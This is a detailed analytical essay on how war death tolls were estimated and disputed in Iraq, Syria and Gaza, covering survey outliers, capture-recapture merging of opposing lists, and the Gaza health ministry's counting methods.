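| Lancet survey, 2004 | 988 (33) | September 2004 | 98,000 excess deaths, without Falluja | 8,000–194,000 |
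| Lancet survey, 2006 | 1,849 (47) | June 2006 | 601,027 violent deaths | 426,369–793,663 |
| Family Health Survey | 9,345 (971) | June 2006 | 151,000 violent deaths | 104,000–223,000 |
| ORB poll | 2,163 (112) | August 2007 | 1,033,000 violent deaths | 946,000–1,120,000 (ORB's own range) |
| University survey, 2011 | 1,960 (98) | June 2011 | 132,000 violent deaths, adults only | 89,000–174,000 |

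These figures cover different periods and different people, so they are not directly comparable. But the 2006 Lancet survey and the Family Health Survey cover the same 40 months, and their estimates differ by a factor of four.

### The same period, side by side

Spagat (2024), in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, made all seven comparable. Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, is not a neutral party. He had been criticising the 2006 Lancet survey in print since at least 2008, and he has written with a member of Iraq Body Count. He later led a household survey of deaths in Gaza. His reanalysis comes with its code, so others can check the arithmetic.

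Each team had applied its death rate to a different figure for Iraq's population, so Spagat began by using one population series for every survey he could recalculate.

The surveys include combatants, because asking a family whether a dead son was a fighter could have put interviewers in danger, but Iraq Body Count's main tally leaves them out. Spagat then added combatant deaths, mostly from the project's yearly round-ups. His total for the period up to mid-2006 is 77,000, compared with 47,668 before. Part of the increase probably comes from civilian deaths that the project recorded later.

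Spagat calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the luck of the sample. For a survey with 47 clusters, a computer draws 47 at random from them, putting each one back after it is drawn, so some turn up more than once and others not at all. It calculates the death toll from that draw, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Bootstrapped intervals tend to be too narrow when a survey has few clusters and a handful of them hold most of the deaths, as in the 2006 Lancet survey. He therefore also gives a wider interval for that survey, using a method that two statisticians designed for such samples.

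He could then cut the death tolls off at the same dates. To the middle of 2006 they look like this:

| Source | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| University survey, household deaths with a death certificate | 62,000 | 35,000–94,000 |
| University survey, deaths of siblings | 71,000 | 50,000–95,000 |
| Family Health Survey, before adjustment | 73,000 | not available |
| Iraq Body Count with combatants | 77,000 | none |
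| University survey, all household deaths | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
| Family Health Survey, as published (rounded) | 150,000 | 110,000–230,000 |
| Lancet survey, 2006, recalculated | 670,000 | 440,000–930,000 |

The last figure is higher than the 601,000 in *The Lancet* because Spagat recalculated it. The wider interval goes as low as 290,000, which is still 60,000 above the top of the Family Health Survey's range. Chance in which clusters were sampled can't explain a gap that big.

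Spagat concludes that the Living Conditions Survey, the Family Health Survey, the university survey and Iraq Body Count belong together, and that the two Lancet surveys and the ORB poll are outliers. The 2004 Lancet survey is an outlier mainly because it is so imprecise. With Falluja included, its estimate is 260,000 violent deaths, with an interval from 65,000 to 640,000, which Spagat compares to forecasting a temperature between −20 and 50 degrees. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte had grouped the sources available by early 2008 in much the same way. She states in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties* (2007) that she had no connection with Iraq Body Count, so the grouping doesn't depend on Spagat's judgment alone.

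The agreement within the main group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Family Health Survey's published figure depends partly on Iraq Body Count's data and can't serve as an independent check on it. The figure includes two large upward adjustments. Interviewers could not reach 115 of the 1,086 clusters, mostly in Anbar and Baghdad, so the researchers filled the gap using Iraq Body Count's data on where people were dying. This led them to assume that the missing Baghdad clusters had four times the death rate of the ones they had visited. The adjustment raised the estimated violent death rate by 36 per cent. They then assumed that families had failed to report 35 per cent of deaths, which the epidemiologist Debarati Guha-Sapir called "an arbitrary fudge factor" in Science (2008).

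The unadjusted figure of 73,000 is very close to Iraq Body Count's 77,000, and the two are independent. But families under-report deaths and newspapers miss them, so both figures could be too low by about the same amount. The Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group thought that as many as half of all violent deaths might have gone unreported. Spagat allows that the true toll might "at a stretch" be double the extended Iraq Body Count figure. The safest estimate is that between 60,000 and 150,000 people had died violently by mid-2006, with the upper half of that range quite possible.

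### The case against the outliers

An estimate can be far from the others and still be right, as Spagat himself points out. If nobody could find anything wrong with the outlying surveys, the sensible conclusion would be that surveys can't measure war deaths, just as a thermometer that reads 100 degrees one minute and 90 the next is useless. The charges against the outlying surveys therefore matter a good deal, and some are stronger than others.

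Spagat mapped the 2004 Lancet clusters and found that they lie along a few main roads looping out of Baghdad, with large areas of the north and south unvisited. The 2006 survey raised a similar concern on a smaller scale. Interviewers picked a main street at random, then a residential street crossing it, then a house. Critics call the result "main-street bias" because houses far from a main street may have had no chance of selection, and bombs and patrols are probably more common near main streets.

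Hagopian and colleagues later laid the 2006 survey's Baghdad clusters over a map of reported civilian deaths and saw no particular pattern. The map shows the density of those deaths across the city, so it can't show whether families near a main street suffered more deaths than families a few streets behind it. Hagopian and colleagues also concede that their own sampling "may have avoided biases that served to overrepresent deaths" in the earlier surveys. Gilbert Burnham, who led the 2006 survey, co-wrote their paper.

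In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to answer basic questions about how his team did the survey. Burnham had already told *Science* that the team did not hold some of the details. To protect people in Iraq, it had asked not to receive anything that identified interviewers or neighbourhoods. Seppo Laaksonen, a survey statistician who had examined the released data, replied that he would not have published national figures without such information.

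Johns Hopkins then barred Burnham for five years from leading research on human subjects, because some forms contained the full names of people interviewed, despite a promise to record none. Les Roberts, a co-author, told Science (2009) that Burnham had asked about the names, had been assured they were incomplete, and could not read the Arabic. In the same article, Guha-Sapir said the sanction had nothing to do with the study's scientific merits.

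That is true of the sanction but less true of what it revealed. ZNetwork (2009) published an essay by Stephen Soldz, a public health researcher and opponent of the war who had publicly relied on the survey. Soldz thought it highly unusual for an association to censure a non-member, but he still withdrew his support for the survey. He reasoned that if the lead researcher had been wrong about what was on the forms, nobody could be sure that the interviewers had chosen households as the paper described.

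Spagat (2010), in *Ethical And Data-Integrity Problems In The Second Lancet Survey Of Mortality*, presents evidence of fabrication and falsification under nine headings. *Defence and Peace Economics*, which published the paper, offered the Lancet team space to respond but received no reply. In a later reanalysis, Spagat points to a cluster that lists 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the survey's stated period had ended. Each recorded death represents about 2,000 deaths in the national estimate, so these 24 add roughly 50,000 to the toll.

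Johns Hopkins did not investigate the evidence of fabrication, so fabrication is still an allegation. Age of Transformation's *How the Pentagon is hiding the dead*, which is hostile to Spagat, objects that many of the anomalies he reports come from comparing the survey with Iraq Body Count. Those anomalies are weak evidence if Iraq Body Count is itself badly incomplete. Burnham and Roberts have defended Riyadh Lafta, who managed the fieldwork, and told PR Watch for *Jousting with the Lancet* that his data from 2004 and 2006 have "multiple points of internal consistency".

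The charge about death certificates is the easiest for an outsider to check. The survey's interviewers asked to see a certificate for 545 deaths and saw one for 501, or 92 per cent. Iraq Body Count (2006) applied that share to the survey's estimate of 601,000 violent deaths, which implies about 550,000 certificates. The health ministry and the Baghdad morgue together knew of about 50,000 violent deaths.

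The Lancet team replied that even before the war the government recorded only a third of deaths, fewer than 40,000 in 2002 when a normal death rate implied 120,000. But Iraq Body Count obtained the official figure for 2002, which was 84,025 without the Kurdish regions, or about 70 per cent of the expected number. Even if officials had recorded only a third of 601,000 violent deaths, they would have known of 200,000, four times as many as they did. The remaining explanation is that local offices kept issuing certificates while central record-keeping collapsed or somebody hid the results, but nobody has shown that this happened. Iraq Body Count had a rival death toll to defend, but its argument rests on the survey's own numbers.

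**The ORB poll.** Spagat and Dougherty (2010), in *Conflict Deaths in Iraq*, show how ORB got its million. Of the people who answered, 20.2 per cent reported a violent death in their household, with 1.26 deaths each on average, and ORB took Iraq to have 4,050,597 households:

0.202 × 1.26 × 4,050,597 ≈ 1,031,000

ORB's estimate depends on respondents having counted only deaths among people who had lived in their household. In that poll, 20 per cent reported a death. ORB also asked about deaths among all relatives in polls six months earlier and six months later, and 26 and 24 per cent reported one. Extended families in Iraq are far larger than households, so the household figure should be much lower than the other two. In the south, 35 per cent had reported a death among their relatives in the first poll, and 7 per cent reported one in their household six months later. But in four central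 governorates, which supplied more than 80 per cent of the estimated deaths, more people reported a death in their household than had reported one among all their relatives.

Spagat and Dougherty also ask what a million deaths would mean for families. If e people die in a population of t, and each person has c relatives, the share of people who lose at least one relative is about:

p = 1 − (1 − e/t)^c

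If a million people had died in a population of 29 million, and each person had 49 relatives, about 82 per cent of people would have lost at least one relative. With 150,000 deaths the share would be 22 per cent, close to the 25 per cent ORB found when it asked about relatives. This calculation assumes that deaths are independent. In fact several members of one family are often killed, but that is unlikely to reduce 82 per cent to 25. ORB's range of plus or minus 8 per cent is also implausibly narrow, since the Living Conditions Survey covered ten times as many households and had an interval about three times as wide. Dougherty works for Iraq Body Count, so the same caution about rivals applies, but the contradictions are again within ORB's own polls.

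### What a press count misses

Roberts accepted none of this. He told Science that a way to verify the findings was to "replicate" them. In 2010 he told the BBC's *Wikileaks* that 600,000 was, if anything, too low, because people tend to under-report deaths. Burnham argued that Iraqis may not have answered government interviewers honestly in the Family Health Survey. His objection has some merit, because the two surveys found similar numbers of non-violent deaths, 372 and 416 a day, and differed only over violent ones, which are the deaths a frightened family would hide. But for the year to June 2006, the Lancet survey estimated 925 violent deaths a day and the Family Health Survey 126, so families would have had to hide about 87 per cent of violent deaths to account for the gap.

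The 2011 university survey comes closest to the replication Roberts asked for, although two of its authors worked for the health ministry. It estimates 62,000 to 110,000 violent deaths for the period in which the Lancet survey estimates 670,000. Hagopian and colleagues think their estimated death rates may be too low because memories had faded and the worst-hit families had fled abroad. But they calculate that the families who emigrated account for about 56,000 deaths, a tenth of the difference between the surveys.

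The Lancet team's criticism of Iraq Body Count is better supported. Burnham and colleagues point out that newspapers in Guatemala reported more than half of political killings in quiet years and under 5 per cent in the most violent ones. Iraq's press had the same weakness. A *New York Times* correspondent told Hagopian that there were too many assassinations each day to cover them all. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which specialises in the statistics of killings, told Columbia Journalism Review that Iraq Body Count is "very good at covering the bombs that go off in markets". It is worse at recording single killings in places without reporters.

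In 2010, WikiLeaks published the US military's internal logs, which researchers could check against Iraq Body Count's database. For *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (2013), Roberts and two co-authors searched the database for a random sample of 2,500 fatal incidents from the logs. They estimated that it already included just under half of the deaths. Hagopian and colleagues cite the same work as finding fewer than one in four, which seems to be the share of incidents rather than deaths. That share would be lower because small incidents are the most numerous and the most likely to be missing.

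Iraq Body Count's own comparison found fewer gaps. Its *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimates that the logs added 15,000 civilian deaths to its count, mostly from incidents that killed one to three people. That is less than a quarter of the 66,000 in the logs. Both sides had to match deaths without names, and HRDAG's *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count* warns that such matching can err in either direction. A matcher may miss a true pair or treat two different killings on the same day as one.

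If Roberts is right that Iraq Body Count recorded only half of the deaths in the logs, treating the logs as a second, independent list, as in capture-recapture, gives a true toll to mid-2006 of about twice 77,000, or 154,000. That is almost exactly the Family Health Survey's published figure. Even a share of one in four gives only 308,000. To reach the Lancet figure of 601,000, the share would have to be 13 per cent. Roberts replies that the press and the army missed many of the same deaths, which would make these results too low. He is probably right that they are too low, but for the Lancet figure to be correct, the press, the army, the morgues and two later surveys would all have to have missed hundreds of thousands of killings.

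### Half a million excess deaths

The university survey and the Lancet survey contradict each other on violent deaths. In 2013 many readers thought the university survey supported the Lancet figure, because its headline result was about half a million deaths. That result was an estimate of excess deaths up to 2011, whereas the Lancet's 601,000 was an estimate of violent deaths up to 2006.

Hagopian and colleagues found a death rate of 2.89 per 1,000 people a year before the war and 4.55 during it. Over eight and a third years, in a country of about 29 million, that difference of 1.66 comes to roughly 400,000 excess deaths, and their year-by-year calculation gives 405,000. But the uncertainty interval for the pre-war rate runs from 1.56 to 4.04, and a pre-war rate of 4.04 would cut the excess to about 120,000.

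Iraq's pre-war death rate is uncertain. The 2006 Lancet survey put it at 5.5 per 1,000 people a year, and Daponte cites a UN estimate of 10. Slate's *New study estimates half a million casualties from Iraq war* (2013) reports that the university researchers were not sure why their rate differed from earlier ones. The 95 per cent interval for their estimate of excess deaths runs from 48,000 to 751,000, which a reader who sees only "half a million" would not know.

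The step from 405,000 to half a million is also weak. The researchers added 55,805 deaths for families who had left Iraq, then rounded the total of 461,000 up to half a million. The 55,805 figure covers all deaths in those families, including people who would have died anyway. Spagat and van Weezel, in *Half a million excess deaths in the Iraq war*, object to both the addition and the rounding. They also say that the interval for non-violent excess deaths extends well below zero, and that non-violent death rates did not rise more in the violent parts of the country than elsewhere.

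That doesn't rule out indirect deaths. Shortages of medicine or electricity could have raised death rates everywhere, which would leave no local pattern. The Family Health Survey found non-violent deaths about 60 per cent more frequent after the invasion than before, though its authors suspect that families had forgotten some of the earlier deaths. Indirect deaths in Iraq may have been very numerous or quite few. The violent toll is much better established, and a model that quotes only the excess-death figure leaves it out.

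### Reporting the number

A rule such as "prefer peer-reviewed studies" would not have helped a reporter choose between the estimates. The 2006 Lancet survey, the Family Health Survey and the university survey all passed peer review in leading medical journals, and so did several papers attacking the Lancet survey. Referees seldom repeat the work they review, and they could hardly have repeated a household survey in Baghdad in 2006. Researchers who reviewed the whole literature also disagreed. Tapp and colleagues criticised Iraq Body Count and the Family Health Survey as undercounts, while Daponte relied on both in the same period.

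Listing every estimate didn't help either, although it seems cautious. The full set of estimates for mid-2006 ranges from 62,000 to 670,000 violent deaths, an elevenfold difference. Without the 2006 Lancet survey, the range is 62,000 to 150,000. The full range is wider because it gives a study with serious known defects the same weight as the rest, not because the war's toll was less certain. As late as 2018, a *Washington Post* article still called the toll "murky".

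A model should therefore leave the outliers out of its range but still mention them, since a user may well have seen one. It could say that the better sources put violent deaths by mid-2006 at roughly 60,000 to 150,000, and that a well-known Lancet survey estimated about 600,000, but later surveys contradict that figure and the survey's methods drew serious criticism. It should have a specific reason for setting a study aside, such as ORB's three polls, because critics look hardest at the figures they find surprising. The Family Health Survey doubled its own raw figure, for example, and this has drawn less criticism than it might have.

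Even the best summary of the evidence needs checking for later corrections. Spagat's February 2024 paper put violent deaths over the war's first 20 years at roughly 200,000, using Iraq Body Count with combatants added. Spagat (2024), *Correction*, raised this mistaken figure to 300,000 in July, so a model that learned it from the original text will understate the toll by 100,000.

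## Syria: combining lists kept by opposing sides

Researchers could rarely work openly in Syria during the war, so household surveys like those that helped settle the argument over Iraq were mostly impossible. Several groups kept lists of the dead, and the government also kept one for a while. OHCHR commissioned HRDAG to merge these lists and later to estimate from their overlaps how many of the dead were on none of them.

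### How the UN count developed

HRDAG's first merged list, published in January 2013, had 59,648 deaths. HRDAG's chronology, *Syria*, gives 92,901 for the second, in June 2013, and 191,369 for the third, in August 2014. All three count people whose name, date of death and place of death were documented. The total doubled between the second and third lists, partly because the war went on for another year and partly because the monitoring groups kept adding earlier deaths. *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (Price, Gohdes and Ball, 2014) found that three groups alone had recorded 116,046 deaths for the period covered by the June 2013 list. Later evidence suggests that some of these were duplicates.

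The UN then stopped counting because, as Bachelet (2021) told the Human Rights Council in *Oral update on the extent of conflict-related deaths*, the war had become too complex and dangerous for OHCHR to maintain its verification standards. The government had also not answered requests for new data in September 2013 and April 2014, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights had declined to share an updated list.

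OHCHR resumed the analysis in 2019 but gave no new total until September 2021, so the latest UN figure remained 191,369 for seven years. The new total was 350,209 identified deaths from March 2011 to March 2021. In June 2022, OHCHR also estimated 306,887 civilian deaths for the same ten years (95 per cent interval 281,443 to 337,971). Of these deaths, 143,350 are documented and 163,537 are inferred. The UN had published no newer figure by January 2025, according to New Lines' *Tallying Syria's War Dead*.

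The last two UN totals draw on eight lists:

| List | Period covered |
|---|---|
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | March 2011 – March 2021 |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights | March 2011 – March 2021 |
| Syrian Centre for Statistics and Research | March 2011 – March 2021 |
| Violations Documentation Centre | March 2011 – February 2020 |
| Damascus Centre for Human Rights Studies | March 2011 – December 2018 |
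| Syria Shuhada | March 2011 – May 2014 |
| Syrian government | March 2011 – November 2012 |
| OHCHR's own records | January 2019 – March 2021 |

### From eight lists to one estimate

Most records were in Arabic, and each group had its own format, so the analysts first had to standardise them. Causes of death came in 38,943 wordings. The analysts coded the 200 most common by hand and sorted the rest by keyword. Standardising works only if a field means the same thing on every list, which isn't always true. In the 2014 work, when a record gave no clear place of death, the analysts sometimes used the province of birth. If they did so again later, that may help explain why Tartus has 31,369 documented deaths, almost as many as Hama. Tartus is a coastal province that saw little fighting but sent many men to the army.

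**Linking records of the same person.** HRDAG's three main lists in 2016 had about 360,000 records, which makes roughly 65 billion possible pairs. According to *Estimating the size of unobserved populations in human rights* (Mejia, 2016), the group used rules about similar names and dates to cut these to 43 million. People then judged whether the two records in each of a sample of pairs described the same person, and a program trained on their decisions classified the rest. If record A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group, and a second program split any group too big to be one person. OHCHR outlines a similar mix of human review and modelling for 2022. That process could link two records even if the dates were a few days apart or the names differed slightly.

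Linking records assumes that a name, a date and a province are enough to tell people apart. A missed match counts one dead person twice and reduces the overlap between lists, which raises both the documented count and the estimate, while a false match lowers both.

Many records lacked the person's age group, sex or civilian status. To fill each gap, a model found similar records that had the information and borrowed a value from one of them, a method called imputation. The analysts repeated this several times, and any variation between the results widened the final interval. Imputation assumes that people with a missing label resemble the labelled people they are compared with. That assumption would fail if, for example, monitors left the status blank mainly for fighters whose families wanted to hide that their relative had fought.

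Because of this step, the 163,537 inferred deaths include some people whose deaths had been recorded. OHCHR had names for 67,884 people whose civilian status was missing or contradictory, and the model classified some of them as civilians. It also restored records that the documented count had excluded because they lacked a full name, a date or a place. Even if all 67,884 were civilians, the other 95,653 inferred deaths would be of people with incomplete records or none.

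**Estimating the unrecorded deaths.** The last step is capture-recapture with several lists. The analysts used a model that divides the dead into hidden groups. The model doesn't name the groups, but one might be people killed in a publicised massacre and another might be people who died alone in a village. It assumes that within a group, being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on another. Both the estimate and its interval depend on this assumption. OHCHR says there is a 95 per cent chance that the true number lies inside the interval, "assuming that the model is correct".

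Dayr al-Zawr province has about as many documented civilian deaths as Dar'a, but the method gives it a far higher estimated total, 38,041. From 2014 to 2017 Islamic State besieged the government-held part of the province's main city, and few people could record deaths there. The interval around the estimate is wide, from 29,221 to 50,771, as it should be where records are sparse.

### Overlap between hostile lists

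Groups on the same side may share informants or copy names from each other, but the government and its opponents were unlikely to. A name that appears on both sides' lists is therefore better evidence of a death than a name on two lists from the same side, and the overlap between opposing lists is a better guide to how many deaths each side missed.

For the 2014 data, the government supplied 2,470 identifiable records, and 1,630 deaths appeared on its list but on none of the four rights groups' lists. The government's list includes no women, which suggests that it was mostly of soldiers and police, and the list that the Observatory shared left soldiers and police out. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the rights groups missed about two-thirds of all deaths. Lists that cover different people overlap very little, and a statistical model that treats them as samples of the same population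 will greatly overestimate the number of unrecorded deaths. Limiting the 2022 estimate to civilians reduces this problem.

When two lists share sources, they overlap more, which makes the estimated death toll too low. In the 2014 data, the Syrian Network for Human Rights had about two-thirds of the names on the Violations Documentation Centre's list but a fifth of those on the Syrian Centre for Statistics and Research's. The two-list formula gives a total of about 136,000 deaths from the Network's and the Documentation Centre's lists. That total is impossible, because the four groups together had already recorded 189,739. The same formula gives about 475,000 from the Network's and the Statistics Centre's lists. A model that uses every list at once can correct for some of this dependence, but analysts have to assume that it captures the right pattern.

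The government's list also ends in November 2012, and only a fifth of the documented deaths occurred before 2013. For the rest, the estimate depends on OHCHR's records and on monitors who mostly sympathised with the uprising. Price and colleagues note that these monitors had trouble getting information from loyalist areas such as Tartus and Latakia. Civilian deaths that neither OHCHR nor the monitors could learn about are also missing from the overlaps between the lists, so the estimate is too low.

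### Why 350,209 and 306,887 both stand

The first figure counts identified deaths among both civilians and fighters. The second estimates civilian deaths only, including unrecorded ones. Neither covers indirect deaths. OHCHR has not estimated how many fighters died, but adding the 138,975 documented non-civilian deaths to the civilian estimate gives about 446,000 violent deaths by March 2021, excluding unrecorded fighters.

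Even UN websites have confused tolls of all deaths with tolls of civilian deaths. ReliefWeb's *High Commissioner for Human Rights to the Human Rights Council* (2021), a meeting summary on the UN's humanitarian news service, reports 350,209 civilians killed in its headline, although its text correctly refers to "identified individuals". The headline figure is 2.4 times the documented civilian toll. A year later, UN News (2022) called 306,887 the highest estimate yet of "conflict-related deaths", leaving out the word "civilian". A chatbot that relied on these two pages might well report that the UN had lowered its toll.

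The UN figures also don't show who killed the 306,887. After quoting the estimate, the European Union's *Syria* (2022) statement put most of the blame on the government and its allies. Other evidence, including the Observatory's breakdown, supports that for civilians, but the UN report did not estimate each side's share. Among documented deaths of all kinds, the report's sources attributed 39 per cent to the government and its allies and 36 per cent to armed groups, with most of the rest unknown.

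### The Observatory's total

The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, which a Syrian exile runs from Britain, publishes higher numbers than the UN. In late 2020 its total was 387,000 deaths, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria War Deaths Reach 387,000 in Slowest Annual Increase, Says Monitor*. That is only about a tenth more than the UN's documented count a few months later, and the UN's stricter rules on names, dates and places could explain the difference.

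In March 2024, the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights' *Syrian Revolution 13 years on* (2024) gave 617,910 deaths, 507,567 of them documented by name. In January 2025 the Observatory's total was 528,592, according to This is Beirut. The newer figure seems to continue the count of named people, and the difference does not mean that the toll fell by about 89,000.

The monitors disagree much more about fighters than about civilians. By March 2024, the Observatory had recorded 164,223 civilian deaths, 12 per cent more than the 146,623 recorded by the Violations Documentation Center (2024). For other deaths, the Observatory had 343,344 and the Center 95,365. Civilians therefore make up about a third of the Observatory's count and three-fifths of the Center's, mainly because the Observatory recorded far more soldiers and militiamen. A model asked for the war's toll could give the Observatory's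 528,592 as a documented count that includes fighters, and add that the UN estimates 306,887 civilian deaths up to March 2021.

Merging the lists tests how complete they are, but not whether the people listed as civilians were civilians. HRDAG took those labels from the lists. It included a death in the 143,350 if at least one source labelled the person a civilian and none disagreed, then used imputation to extend the same labels to other records. If every monitor had listed some rebels as civilians, the estimate would contain the same error. The risk is real. In 2014, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, the Observatory included 24,275 rebel fighters in a civilian total of 75,487. The Syrian Network for Human Rights had recorded 231,495 civilian deaths by January 2025, far more than the merged list that includes its records. Later killings are too few to explain the gap, so other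 groups had probably labelled many of the same people differently, or the records lacked details that the UN required.

### Objections from a statistician and from Damascus

Mejia showed how unstable such estimates can be. Three groups gave HRDAG their lists in 2013 and updated versions in 2014. Mejia used both versions to estimate all deaths in the province of Homs from January 2012 to April 2013. The best-fitting model gave 30,738 deaths with the 2013 lists and 121,998 with the 2014 ones. Mejia also warned that groups which publish their records online can copy from one another, and that nobody knows how much they do.

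Mejia called the Homs figures illustrative and noted that HRDAG had matched the records with a program in 2013 and with human reviewers in 2014. The change in matching probably explains much of the jump. The Statistics Centre's list for Homs barely changed in size, from 5,647 names to 5,543, but the number of names found on no other list rose from 798 to 4,171. The reviewers seem to have missed thousands of matches.

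OHCHR's later figures support the same conclusion. Its 2021 list has 176,103 deaths up to the end of 2014, fewer than the 191,369 in the 2014 report, which covered deaths only up to April of that year and used fewer sources. The 2014 total, described as a minimum, was therefore probably too high. This is a reason to distrust the Homs estimate of 121,998, but it also shows how much the totals depend on how records are linked. The 2022 analysis used more lists and a newer model. Copying between groups is still a problem for it, though that would make the estimate too low.

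The Syrian government's objections were more general. In March 2022 it told the Human Rights Council that the mandate of the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria was politicised and "lacked credibility and objectivity", according to UN Geneva (2022). That September it called the Commission's reports politicised and biased, according to a meeting summary by the Geneva Centre (2022). Neither statement disputed a death toll, and the Commission, which investigates abuses, is separate from the OHCHR team that produced the count. For deaths after 2012, the count relied heavily on lists kept by the government's opponents. The government could fairly have complained about this, but OHCHR had asked it for records covering all ten years, and the ones it supplied stop in November 2012.

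### Graves and prison records since December 2024

The estimate is weakest for people who died in custody, because the state hid those deaths. For 2011 to 2015, HRDAG found 12,270 documented deaths in detention and estimated 17,723 in all. By June 2024, the Syrian Network for Human Rights (2024) had counted 15,383 deaths from torture since the war began. Rebels overthrew the government that December and opened the prisons. By March 2025, the Network's count was 45,332, according to Prensa Latina's *Around 400,000 civilians documented killed in Syria war* (2025).

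The count probably tripled because the Network reclassified missing prisoners as dead, not because investigators found 30,000 bodies in three months. The Network had listed about 136,000 people as detained or disappeared under the old government, and some 24,200 of them had come out alive by late December 2024, according to The Express Tribune (2024). The Network's founder, Fadel Abdulghany, told New Lines that most of the others had died under torture, citing thousands of death certificates and visits to the reopened prisons. That is a reasonable inference, but it is not yet a documented count of more than 100,000 deaths.

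Those deaths also cannot simply be added to the UN's 306,887. New Lines reports that the UN left out missing detainees because its method required confirmation that they had died. But the 163,537 inferred deaths in that total may already include some of them, since the statistical model estimates the number of unrecorded deaths without identifying who died. If most of the missing are dead, the true civilian toll could still be above the top of the UN's range.

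Bodies are being found slowly. In June 2025, the Syrian Network for Human Rights (2025) documented the bodies of 22 civilians found in wells, abandoned buildings and suspected mass graves, who had apparently died before the government fell. The Observatory's total for January 2025 includes thousands of earlier deaths that it could confirm only after prisons and graves became accessible, though Arab News (2025) noted that AFP could not verify the figures.

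Nobody seems to have used this evidence to check the UN estimate yet. If the estimate is right, the merged list names between 47 and 69 per cent of the civilians killed by March 2021, depending on how many of the 67,884 people of unclear status were civilians. Investigators who identify bodies could check what share of them are on the list. A much lower share would suggest that the UN's figure is too low, although prison graves alone would not be a fair sample. Outsiders can't do this because, as of January 2025, the UN had not published the names.

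## Gaza: testing the health ministry's count

Gaza's health ministry publishes the names of most of the people it counts as killed, which the UN had not done for Syria, so researchers have been able to compare its count with UN staff records, obituaries and a household survey. They had good reason to check, because the ministry is part of the Hamas government, and Hamas is a party to the war, which began with its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. However, in 2023 officials described the ministry's staff as a mix of recent Hamas hires and older civil servants from the rival party, Fatah, with the Palestinian Authority in the West Bank paying salaries.

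WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency, put the total at 74,812 deaths on 5 December 2026 in *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*. It credits "medical sources", but the figure continues the health ministry's series, which had reached 74,772 on 26 November according to Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*.

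### How the ministry records a death

In the first weeks of the war, hospital staff sent the ministry's information centre each dead person's name, age, sex and Palestinian ID number. Outsiders can use the ID number to look for the same person in other registers. The first list, covering deaths up to 26 October 2023, had about 6,750 names, and the ministry reported another 281 deaths of people it had not identified.

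This system began to collapse in late 2023 as the fighting damaged hospitals and cut them off. At one point, only three of the eight hospitals responsible for reporting deaths could send data. The ministry turned to first responders and other sources, and recorded many deaths without names. By 31 March 2024, it cited "reliable media sources" for 15,070 deaths, 46 per cent of its total.

Zaher al-Wahaidi, who ran the information centre, later said that this was a mistranslation of "reliable sources" and that the ministry did not use press reports. But in February 2024 the ministry had said it used estimates from media reports for deaths in northern Gaza, and it is still unclear how it counted those deaths. The ministry's list of names was also poor at the time. In April 2024, Michael Spagat, the economist who reanalysed the Iraq surveys, found missing, duplicate or invalid ID numbers in about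 a seventh of the entries.

To identify more of the dead, the ministry let families report deaths by phone or through an online form. A report raises the total only if the body never reached a hospital. If the person had passed through a hospital without being identified, staff add the name and delete one unidentified entry. For example, if the total is 33,000, including 12,000 unidentified deaths, and families identify 1,000 of them, the total stays at 33,000 and the number unidentified falls to 11,000. Of the people whose deaths families reported through the form in July 2024, 55 per cent had passed through a hospital, 22 per cent were buried without reaching one, and 23 per cent were missing or presumed to be under rubble.

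Deleting the right number of entries requires knowing which bodies reached a hospital, and a wrong guess can leave someone counted twice or remove a real death. Families may also have a reason to report a natural death as a war death, because widows used the form to qualify for government assistance. The ministry therefore requires families to submit the case to a judicial committee, and the public prosecutor checks that the person died and that the war was the cause.

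By August 2024, the major hospitals still functioning were again sending data automatically, and the unidentified share had fallen to 18 per cent. But until October 2024 the ministry could publish a name from the form before the judicial review. In 2025 it removed many of these names pending investigation, which Spagat called "a big clean-up operation". Al-Wahaidi said that some of the people had died of natural causes, while others were in prison or were missing without enough evidence that they had died. The earlier lists did include living people, but Gabriel Epstein of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, found that the removals only slightly lowered the share of women and children, so he saw no reason to suspect deliberate inflation.

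### Deaths added late

The total has risen by far more than the number of people killed since a ceasefire took effect on 11 October 2025. *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 7 October 2025* (2025), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), gives a total of 67,173 four days before the ceasefire, and it has since risen by 7,639. Over almost the same period, WAFA counts 1,739 people killed and 859 bodies recovered. Most of the remaining 5,000 or so are presumably earlier deaths that the committee has since confirmed. A model that treated the whole increase as killings since the ceasefire would overstate them more than fourfold.

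The same delay probably explains a discrepancy in the figures for 2025. According to WHO, health authorities in Gaza reported 25,718 deaths that year, bringing the war's toll to 71,271. The ministry's annual report, covered in Safa's *بنسبة 70.1%.. الاستهداف المباشر للاحتلال يتصدر أسباب الوفيات بغزة خلال 2025* (2026), lists 24,650 deaths from all causes, including illness, and attributes 70.1 per cent of them, about 17,300, to direct Israeli attack. That is over 8,000 fewer than the ministry added to the war's toll that year. Both figures can be right if the annual report counts deaths by when they occurred and the war's toll counts them by when the ministry confirmed them. In that case, by the end of 2025 the ministry had recorded about 54,000 violent deaths that occurred before that year.

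### Earlier wars and the first weeks

The ministry's totals for three earlier wars were close to the ones the UN later published:

| War | Ministry | UN | Ministry higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 1,440 | 1,385 | 4.0% |
| 2014 | 2,310 | 2,251 | 2.6% |
| 2021 | 260 | 256 | 1.6% |

This record was a good reason to take the ministry's figures seriously in October 2023. It is weaker evidence for the reliability of later figures, because the earlier wars lasted weeks rather than years and killed far fewer people.

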